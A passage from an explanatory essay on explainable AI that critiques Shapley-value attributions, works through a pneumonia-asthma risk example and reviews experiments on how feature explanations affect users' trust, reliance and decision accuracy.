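| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so only feature 1 is relevant. For the Shapley values, take the average output with neither feature known (0.75), with only feature 1 known (1), with only feature 2 known (1.25) and with both known (1):

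feature 1 = 1/2 × (1 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1.25) = 0

feature 2 = 1/2 × (1.25 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The attribution assigns no credit to the feature that determines the prediction and all of it to the other feature. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples of models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, so the problem isn't limited to models whose output jumps suddenly.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the difference between the output and the average among the features, and here that difference is 0.25 above average. Learning feature 1 raises the expected output if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by the same amount if feature 2 is known, so the two effects cancel. The arithmetic is sound and describes the model correctly, but most people who see a bar of length zero will conclude that the feature did not matter, which here would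 be badly wrong. I think the critics are right about how people will read the score.

The critics also proposed a correction in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which traces the problem to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value to each combination of features, rather than to Shapley's formula. The corrected rule gives a combination the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

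The repair has drawbacks. Adding a feature can never undo a guarantee, so no corrected score is negative. A doctor could not see from these scores that asthma had lowered a patient's risk. For complex models, checking a guarantee over every possible input takes too long, so the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks it against a sample of cases.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but the average overlap varied widely. When they ranked features by absolute SHAP score, the average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and zero for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, and a user would still have to decide which one to measure.

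Other defenders point to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence based on discoveries published in leading journals and on the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, which is fair. A discovery would count in SHAP's favour if someone had confirmed it by other means, but a citation count doesn't show how often that happened.

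### What to do when methods disagree

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the three correct answers for the patient with asthma showed. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat attributions as statistics, which reduce a complicated function to a few numbers much as an average reduces a set of data. Like any statistic, an attribution is useful only if people know which question it answers.

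Mathematicians became confident that they had captured the idea of computability partly because several quite different definitions turned out to be equivalent. Definitions of feature importance have not turned out to be equivalent, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be formalising the same idea. They prefer explanations that answer a clear question. For example, a counterfactual explanation answers "What would have to change to get a different prediction?" for one case, but the answer may not apply to others.

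This suggests choosing the question before the method. If two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity but disagree, at least one estimate is inaccurate, and more samples may help.

People often choose SHAP because it is popular, or ask specialists whether the results look right. Létoffé and colleagues cite recent papers, including ones on breast cancer and batteries, that recommend expert assessment or further interpretation, which they consider error-prone for complex models. Some people stop looking at the values. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post, who wrote a thesis on acute-care clinicians and decision-support software, had not yet met a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. That is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the difficulty of deciding what the numbers mean.

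The choice of method matters more if the person making it has something to hide. In the talk that Hullman describes, von Luxburg separated cooperative situations from adversarial ones, such as a lender explaining why it refused a loan. The lender has little reason to reveal exactly what would change its decision, and with so many methods and settings available, it can pick a technically defensible explanation that leaves out the feature it wants to hide. An outside auditor could collect many decisions with their explanations and check that they are consistent. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes, and they are not optimistic about such audits.

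### Convincing explanations

Asking specialists whether an explanation looks right measures how plausible it is. A cardiologist can judge whether blood pressure should matter for a patient, but not whether the model used it.

The distinction matters most when developers use such judgments to choose or train an explanation method. Suppose a hospital's model relies on the ward code for 20 of every 100 patients and on sensible medical features for the rest. A faithful display shows the ward code for those 20 patients, which looks odd to the doctors. They prefer a rival display that lists age and earlier admissions for all 100. If the developer follows their preference, the hospital loses the 20 warnings that would have been most useful. Training an explainer on the doctors' ratings would gradually have the same effect, because it would move the explanations towards what doctors already believe,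 whatever the model does.

Testing how people read explanations is useful because an explanation that nobody understands or accepts does no good. These tests should come only after checking that the explanations are faithful to the model. Doctors can reasonably choose between two layouts of the same contributions, but they shouldn't be choosing which contributions are true.

Users do not reliably notice when an explanation is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which incorrect explanations still raised trust, and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it.

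### Does correctness help people?

Developers usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training one so that they could set exactly how correct the explanations were.

Each participant saw curves of 200 points. The researchers had added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each curve. An added peak made the curve Class A, and an added valley made it Class B. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that was supposed to have decided the AI's answer.

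One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways to overlap the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. A correct heatmap alone did not reveal the class, because participants still had to notice whether the marked part was a peak or a valley. In this simulatability test, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without. Guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

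| Overlap with the true region | People | Average accuracy without feedback | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers ruled out a further loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold below which more errors make no difference. A simpler explanation is that people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

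At 70% overlap, the heatmap still covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered, yet nobody in that group scored above 75%.

Correct explanations did not guarantee understanding either. When the heatmap was in the right place, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, but many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Participants were also poor judges of how well they had done. At full correctness, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, where hardly anyone could predict its answers.

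Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the shifted heatmaps harmed users or just failed to help them. Real attribution methods make messier errors than a sideways shift, and nobody knows where those errors would fall on the experiment's scale. The simulated AI was also always right, so any explanation that was correct about the AI was correct about the task. A faithful explanation of the hospital model that relies on ward codes would be correct about the model but medically odd. Baer and colleagues suggest that future work vary these two kinds of correctness separately.

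### The case for readable models

Following Cynthia Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes for high-stakes decisions would remove most of these difficulties. Günther and colleagues quote her 2019 description of explanations added to a finished model as "misleading and often wrong". The argument is that if a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong for some inputs, usually without any indication of which. In a readable model, such as a short logistic regression, the calculation itself is the explanation.

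The usual answer is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. People sensibly use averages, which leave out nearly everything about a set of data. Ribeiro and colleagues required LIME's explanations to be faithful only near the case being explained. I think this answer works if the user has a narrow question and the explanation comes with a measure of how well it fits. It works much less well when a doctor sees a bar chart with no stated baseline or question.

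Simple models can also become hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds of features matter. Generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, are easy to read at first but, as Hullman's post explains, become harder to interpret as developers add interactions between features.

The main dispute is whether readable models are less accurate, and Rudin argues that they often are not. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the opposite view of models with built-in explanations, such as networks that classify a picture by comparing it with typical examples. According to its introduction, these models often perform worse than conventional ones, and developers usually have to retrain from scratch to build one. Both claims can be true, since neither covers every model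 and classifying photographs is a different task from analyzing a table of patient records.

The self-driving planner with CW-Net is an intermediate case. Its readable layer barely reduced performance in simulated driving, but the concept names were often inaccurate, so people could read the last step of the calculation and still misunderstand what went into it.

A hospital working with a few dozen features can fit a readable model and a black box to the same records and compare them on later patients, without settling the general dispute. This takes little effort compared with the harm a bad risk score could do. If the readable model does as well, the hospital has no good reason to deploy the black box and then argue about how to explain it. The same comparison isn't possible for a system that summarises a patient's notes in ordinary language, because nobody has built a readable model that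 can do that.

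## How users judge a prediction from feature contributions

A doctor who sees feature contributions beside a prediction can use them to decide whether to act on it. Ribeiro and colleagues had this use in mind for LIME. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The display shows sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor accepts or rejects the prediction using what she already knows. Her reasoning has four steps:

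1. She sees which features drove the output, and in which direction.
2. She compares them with her own knowledge.
3. She discounts any feature that should not have counted.
4. She asks whether the decision still stands.

A hospital that admits patients with a risk of death of 40% or above would send home the patient whose risk the model put at 38%. The display starts from the average risk of 10%, adds 13.3 points for age and 22.3 for low oxygen, and subtracts 7.7 for asthma. The doctor knows that asthma doesn't protect patients, and she suspects that earlier asthma patients survived because they went straight to intensive care. When she removes the asthma contribution, the risk rises to about 46%, which is above the threshold, so the advice to send the patient home depended on a feature she rejects.

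If the asthma contribution had been −1.5, removing it would have left the risk at 39.5%. She could then have objected to the feature and still accepted the advice.

Discounting asthma treats it as if it had no effect, but it may well make this patient more likely to die. The display has no number for that effect, so the 46% is not an estimate of the patient's true risk.

### Subtracting a contribution and removing the feature

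When the software hides the asthma entry, the model outputs 50%, not the 46% that asthma's Shapley value suggests. The figures differ because Shapley values split each interaction equally among its features, a rule that *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) states for independent features. Asthma contributes −4 points on its own, and its interactions contribute −2 with age, −4 with low oxygen and −2 with both together.

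asthma's contribution = −4 − 2/2 − 4/2 − 2/3 = −7.7

effect of hiding asthma = −4 − 2 − 4 − 2 = −12

The other 4.3 points are inside the bars for age and low oxygen, where the doctor cannot see them. With asthma hidden, age would contribute 15 instead of 13.3, and low oxygen 25 instead of 22.3.

Here the doctor reaches the same decision either way. With a threshold of 48%, her mental arithmetic would lead her to send home a patient whom the model would admit if it ignored asthma. Subtracting a feature's contribution leaves half of each of its two-way interactions and two thirds of each of its three-way interactions in the total. Mental discounting is therefore exact only when the rejected feature does not interact with the others, and an ordinary bar chart doesn't show whether it does.

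People are unlikely to notice the problem, because sharing credit equally feels natural. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a study in which 33 people assigned credit in very simple models. In one, a fever adds 2 to a score, a cough adds 2, and having both adds another 6, so a patient with both scores 10. People's answers agreed with the Shapley values, which give each symptom 5. But someone who decides the cough shouldn't count and subtracts its 5 points gets a score of 5, while the model gives a patient with only a fever a score of 2.

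If the display also showed the interactions between pairs of features, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposes, the doctor could remove asthma's main effect and both of its pairwise interactions in full. She would get 49.7%, which is slightly off only because of the three-way interaction. A button that hides the feature and runs the model again would be simpler.

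Retraining the model without the feature is a different operation, and it may not change the predictions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes simulated data in which sex was closely correlated with a feature called hours. Refitting the model without sex did not change its predictions at all, because hours carried the same information. A hospital that retrained its model without the asthma entry might likewise get a model that infers asthma from inhaler prescriptions.

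### Simulated users who discount perfectly

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the discounting rule on simulated users, which were short programs. They again used models that classify book and DVD reviews, and randomly declared 25% of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed after they deleted those features from the review.

Without access to that result, the simulated user took a LIME explanation of up to ten words, subtracted the contributions of any untrustworthy words, and mistrusted the prediction if the remaining total supported the opposite class. Over 100 runs, its judgments matched the correct ones significantly better with LIME than with three other kinds of explanation, for every model and both sets of reviews.

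Two of those rivals were at a disadvantage because they listed words without contributions, so their simulated users mistrusted a prediction if any untrustworthy word appeared. If each of ten listed words has a one-in-four chance of being untrustworthy, the list will include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time, and a user who follows that rule will reject nearly every prediction. The comparison still shows why contributions are more useful than a bare list of features. A user who sees the size of each contribution can tell a minor objection from one that changes the decision.

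The test measures faithfulness. It showed that subtracting the contributions LIME assigns to words predicts fairly well what the model would do without those words. Because Ribeiro and colleagues picked the untrustworthy features at random, a prediction could be right or wrong whether or not it counted as "trustworthy".

A second simulation tested more directly whether explanations help users choose the more accurate model. The researchers added ten spurious features, which correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of models that performed almost equally well on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user marked every artificial feature in a handful of explanations, counted how many predictions depended on the marked features, and chose the model with fewer such predictions.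 It picked the better model more often with LIME than with an explanation method that removes words one at a time.

Both simulations assume that users recognise every bad feature, never reject a good one, and do the subtraction without error. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt all of this. The researchers showed 350 people predictions of whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, from models deliberately biased against women. Participants who saw a bar for gender often wrote that they were trying to ignore it. But one participant, even after a warning about the bias, accepted a "late" prediction for a woman because "They seem to have more negatives than positives," although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the gender bar.

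Other participants saw the borrower's university instead of gender, and the model counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant. Some of them did the same, writing that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". They had not recognised the bias, so they could not discount it. Overall, the explanations made people's decisions less equal between men and women, whichever feature they saw.

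### Why contributions alone cannot show where a model errs

A doctor usually wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, which is a different question from whether it used a feature she dislikes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a user might learn from an explanation:

- The task boundary, f, separates the cases by their true answers, such as patients who will die from patients who will survive.
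- The model boundary, g, separates them by the model's answers.
- The model's errors, z, are the cases in which f and g differ.

Feature attribution software computes contributions from g. If the screen hides the prediction, these contributions can help people work out what the model will predict, which is the ability a simulatability test measures. Once the screen shows the prediction for a patient, the user wants to learn about f or z instead. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from g alone cannot help the user do this better than the prediction does, unless the user brings some knowledge of the task.

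In the asthma patient's case, for example, the hospital's records, the model, the 38% and the −7.7 could all be the same whether asthma really protects people or asthma patients survived only because they got intensive care. The doctor can't tell from the display which explanation is true. To do that, she has to know how the hospital treats asthma.

Chen, Feng and colleagues use the example of an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether that association is correct.

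Users can use two kinds of knowledge to judge a prediction. The first is about relevance, or whether a feature should count at all. A nurse would use it to reject a risk score based on the ward code. The second is about mechanism, or how a feature should affect the prediction. The doctor uses it to reject asthma's negative contribution while accepting that asthma matters.

The theorem assumes that the displayed prediction is the best the model can offer, which is slightly unrealistic if the screen shows only "low risk". In that case, contributions that almost cancel out would show that the prediction was close to the threshold. Models tend to make more mistakes on such predictions, so even a user with no medical knowledge would get some warning. Displaying the predicted risk of 38% next to the 40% threshold would give the same warning more directly.

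### Agreement with and without intuition

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, though they say it does not directly test their theorems. Participants used two features, age and education, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a prediction and which of the two features had mattered more to it. The researchers made up both the prediction and the feature ranking to control how well they fitted people's beliefs.

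Of the participants, 106 saw the features labeled only "A" and "B", which left them little basis for judging the prediction. They agreed with it 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names. The experiment cannot show that this was over-reliance, as the researchers describe it, because the predictions were made up and were neither right nor wrong. Under the researchers' own theory, someone who knows nothing about a task does best to follow the model.

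The more informative comparison involves the 70 people who saw the features' real names and believed that education and age both raise income, with education raising it more. Every profile combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, such as a master's degree at 24 or a middle-school education at 48. These participants would therefore expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less.

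| Prediction | Feature shown as important | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As the participant would expect | Education | 90.7% |
| As the participant would expect | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the difference between them shows the effect of the explanation. An explanation that conflicted with people's beliefs lowered agreement by about seven percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The prediction mattered far more, since agreement fell by about 60 points when it was the opposite of what people expected. Most people seem to have formed their own answer and then checked whether the AI's matched it, so the second step of the procedure adjusted their judgment only slightly, if at all.

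### How 26 people overrode an AI

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 26 people were asked to think aloud, to find out what people think when they accept or reject a prediction. Half predicted incomes from census data, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with the AI's predictions, ten of which were correct.

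Participants saw LIME contributions, shown as bars or highlighted words, for eight of the cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the one who knew that truck drivers can earn good money and decided to "ignore the AI prediction". Others thought something in the explanation was wrong, as in the discounting procedure. A third group noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

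The table adds the two tasks together and shows how often people's final answers were right.

| AI's prediction | Person's first answer | Right after seeing contributions | Right after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

The first row is the most worrying, because people who had been right on their own gave up the right answer in 18 of 31 cases when they saw a wrong prediction with contributions. In eight of those cases, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, sometimes after looking at only part of it. In the remaining four, they completed the second step of the procedure and disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words were meaningless,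 but still followed the AI.

People also made the opposite mistake. In six cases where both they and the AI had been right, seeing the contributions led them to a wrong answer, mostly because they objected to some detail. One participant complained that "the weight for occupation is not high enough". Under the discounting rule, an objection like this should matter only if it changes the decision, but few people can say precisely how much weight an occupation deserves.

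Examples worked better overall. Average accuracy on the two tasks was about 71% on both with examples, 60.6% and 64.4% with contributions, and about 60% without any AI. The theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues suggests that the examples helped because they came with true answers, which gave people information about the task and the model's errors. Contributions computed from the model alone cannot provide that information. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both of the similar cases. It was also wrong about the new case every time, but people answered correctly in 20 of the 23.

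Positive and negative bars that nearly cancel can also be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. But participants rarely noticed this pattern, and it was common even when the AI was right.

The study was small, and many participants worked with machine learning, so the exact percentages mean little. Some of the "right" first answers must have been lucky guesses, especially on the income task, which had only two options, and people who guessed had no good reason to stick to their answer. But luck affected both contributions and examples, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

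Participants often misjudged which display helped them. Of the eleven who preferred feature contributions, seven did better with examples. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less", while others liked the highlights because they could scan the text faster.

### When the user's intuition is wrong

The procedure depends on the user's knowledge being sound. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts a prediction whenever its contributions look sensible to her. The more often she also accepts wrong predictions, the weaker her acceptance is as evidence that a prediction is right.

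| The doctor's intuition | Accepts, of 80 right | Accepts, of 20 wrong | Share right among those she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Unable to tell right from wrong | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Shares the model's mistakes | 56 | 18 | 76% |

In the second row, she gains nothing from reading the explanations, although she probably feels more confident. In the third row, she would do better to accept every prediction without reading its explanation. This can easily happen when a doctor and a model have learned from the same patients. A doctor who has watched asthma patients do well at this hospital for years, and has never asked why, will find −7.7 reasonable. Her agreement comes from the same misleading cases the model learned from, so it isn't an independent check.

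People who build models also risk confirmation bias when they check feature importance against their intuition. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns of this and describes managers at one company who declared a model "useful" based entirely on its list of important features.

People can also reject a useful feature because it seems irrelevant. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helped a model detect fakes, although most people would dismiss it. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. The word was therefore a valid clue in that collection, but it might be spurious elsewhere.

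A prediction can be correct even when it relies on an illegitimate feature. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 people decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two groups saw the same recommendations, but one saw highlighted words related to gender and the other saw highlighted words related to the job. People overrode the AI more often when they saw the gendered words, but they were no better at identifying its mistakes. A decision-maker may have good moral or legal reasons to reject a prediction based on gender, but doing so does not necessarily make her more accurate.

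Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding the model's record to the explanation, such as a note that it is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. This would help users whose intuition is poor, and it would have shown them that "Chicago" was a useful clue. The record would not help with the asthma patient. Earlier patients with asthma mostly survived, as the model predicted, so the model's record on them would look excellent, but the doctor would still need to know that they survived in intensive care.

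## What experiments show about explanations and trust

An explanation can make people trust an AI more and follow it more often while making their decisions worse. Experiments therefore have to measure trust, reliance and decision accuracy separately, but many measure only one.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Suppose a user decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI advising her is right on 80. Without explanations, she follows 72 of its correct outputs and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong output gives her the right answer, so she gets another 12 cases right and scores 84. With explanations, she follows 78 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones, and scores 82.

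| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs she follows, of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs she follows, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Reliance: all outputs she follows | 80 | 94 |
| Underreliance: correct outputs she rejects | 10% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance: wrong outputs she follows | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 84 | 82 |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this definition of overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the example, she gets six more cases right because her underreliance falls, but eight more wrong because her overreliance rises. A researcher who counted only how often she followed the AI would see a rise from 80 to 94 and might well call it a success.

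With a better AI, one that is right on 90 of 100 cases, the same change in how often she follows correct and wrong outputs would have raised her score from 87 to almost 90. The change improves her score only if the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. Two experiments can therefore find that the same explanation has opposite effects on accuracy. Even with the better AI, though, she would do no worse by copying every output without reading the explanations.

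Agreement doesn't prove reliance either, since a user may have reached the same answer alone. For numerical predictions, researchers can ask people for an estimate before and after they see the AI's and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million and raises that to $1.3 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million, they have given the prediction a weight of 0.75.

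### Apartment prices and a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They used a linear regression and showed some participants its actual coefficients, so there was no doubt that the explanation was faithful.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone with access to a model saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they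 did not rely on the model more, since their own price estimates were just as far from its predictions as the other group's were. In a repeat with lower prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who were shown that coefficient could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than participants who saw the model as a black box.

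The likely reason is that the coefficients took up participants' attention. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a one-line note pointing out unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

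For ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

### Contributions and confidence scores

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not it improves their understanding.

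Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Others saw these plus an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out.

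On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person wrote them.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the numerical example above. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from these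 obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

Confidence scores are useful because they show where mistakes are likely. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A user who knew nothing about the model could lower her error rate by reading those 25 carefully. Feature contributions help her find mistakes only if she has knowledge of her own to compare them with.

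The scores were this good only because the researchers had adjusted them using separate data. The network's original scores did not match how often it was right, a common fault in neural networks. Even after the adjustment, a user cannot tell from the score which one of 25 confident answers is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues combined explanations with the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the display highlighted evidence for both possible answers, and when it was high, only for the AI's answer. People agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

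Everyone who saw an explanation also saw the confidence score, so the experiment shows that explanations had no measurable effect beyond that of the score. It did not test whether explanations could replace the score.

On the beer reviews, people who saw human-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence were more likely to rate its help useful than those who saw only the confidence score (70% compared with 57%), but their decisions were no better.

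### Accuracy figures and a map of uncertainty

Past accuracy is even simpler to show than confidence, since it is one figure for the whole model. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 196 people were asked to imagine choosing between two AI systems for a company. Both systems recognised handwritten digits. One had a test accuracy of 99% and a validation accuracy of 80%, and the other scored 95% and 90%. The researchers meant the first model's large gap between the two figures as a warning that it had partly memorised its data. Participants, who had read an explanation of the two measures, trusted the second model more, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.70.

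A group of 100 people then compared two more models using Unsupervised DeepView, a method that combines a global explanation with local ones. It draws a map on which each point is an image from the dataset, and marks the images where the model is uncertain or easily fooled by small changes to the image. A few example digits, labeled "certain" or "uncertain", appear beside the map. Both models had the same accuracy figures, so only the pictures could affect people's preference. The group placed more trust in the model with fewer uncertain points, with an effect size of 0.52.

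Newen and colleagues conclude that the method supports trust calibration, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Of the 85 people who said what they based their judgment on, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the example digits. Looking at the digits is a reasonable check, because anyone can see whether the model is uncertain about a messy 7 or a clear one. Counting uncertain points is much riskier, because a badly overconfident model would mark hardly any images as uncertain, and people who count points would prefer it.

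The picture also had no clear advantage over the accuracy figures. People who had seen it were no more satisfied with their explanation than the 96 who had seen only the figures. They did not trust it more, and they mistrusted it slightly more. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the 5% level they had set. Several participants found the map's shaded background confusing.

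All of these results concern stated trust. Participants did not have to classify digits with a model's help, so the study provides no evidence about whether people relied on the model or made better decisions.

### Warning people about a model's limits

If people tend to trust explained systems too much, an obvious remedy is to tell them what the system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their hypotheses in advance. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each assessed an AI's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. With each photograph they saw:

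- a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma
- a reliability score, which was low if the photograph was unlike the model's training data
- a heatmap of the areas that mattered, made with integrated gradients, beside an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert

For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Participants whose accuracy estimates were in the top 10% earned a bonus.

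Each group received a different introduction. One group saw no example predictions. Others saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

People who read that warning gave an average trust rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples, although one would expect the warning to lower trust. Admitting a weakness may have made the developer seem more honest, or the extra information may have made the system look more thoroughly tested. But the warned group had also seen two examples, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning. Those two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in estimated accuracy. According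 to the abstract, disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration when people rated individual cases, but the experiment gives little reason to attribute this effect to the warning itself.

The calibration results also need careful interpretation. Ventura and colleagues divided the photographs into five sets with different shares of correct predictions and gave each participant one set. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and benchmarks such as the accuracy of the predictions that person had seen. On average, the set explained 30.6% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introduction explained only a further 3.2%. The researchers infer that people noticed the quality of the predictions they saw.

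Some of that 30.6% would appear even if nobody had noticed a difference in quality between the sets. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70, people whose set was 70% correct would be perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 90% correct would be 20 points off, so the set would explain all of the variation in calibration. The ratings themselves are better evidence, and the set explained 6.4% of the variation in them. Even this smaller effect may come from people responding to the scores on the screen rather than to the predictions' real quality.

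Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often affected trust and reliance more than a stated accuracy or confidence figure. People can observe accuracy only if they learn the right answers, as the participants judging book reviews did. A hospital could show doctors whether earlier predictions were correct.

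The experiment also raises doubt about whether questionnaires can separate trust from related ideas. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy were strongly correlated, at 0.87 to 0.93. Researchers define these ideas differently, but participants apparently moved all three sliders to roughly the same place. Participants' general inclination to trust AI predicted how much they trusted the predictions, but their knowledge of AI and of the warning signs of skin cancer did not.

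### Experiments with clinicians

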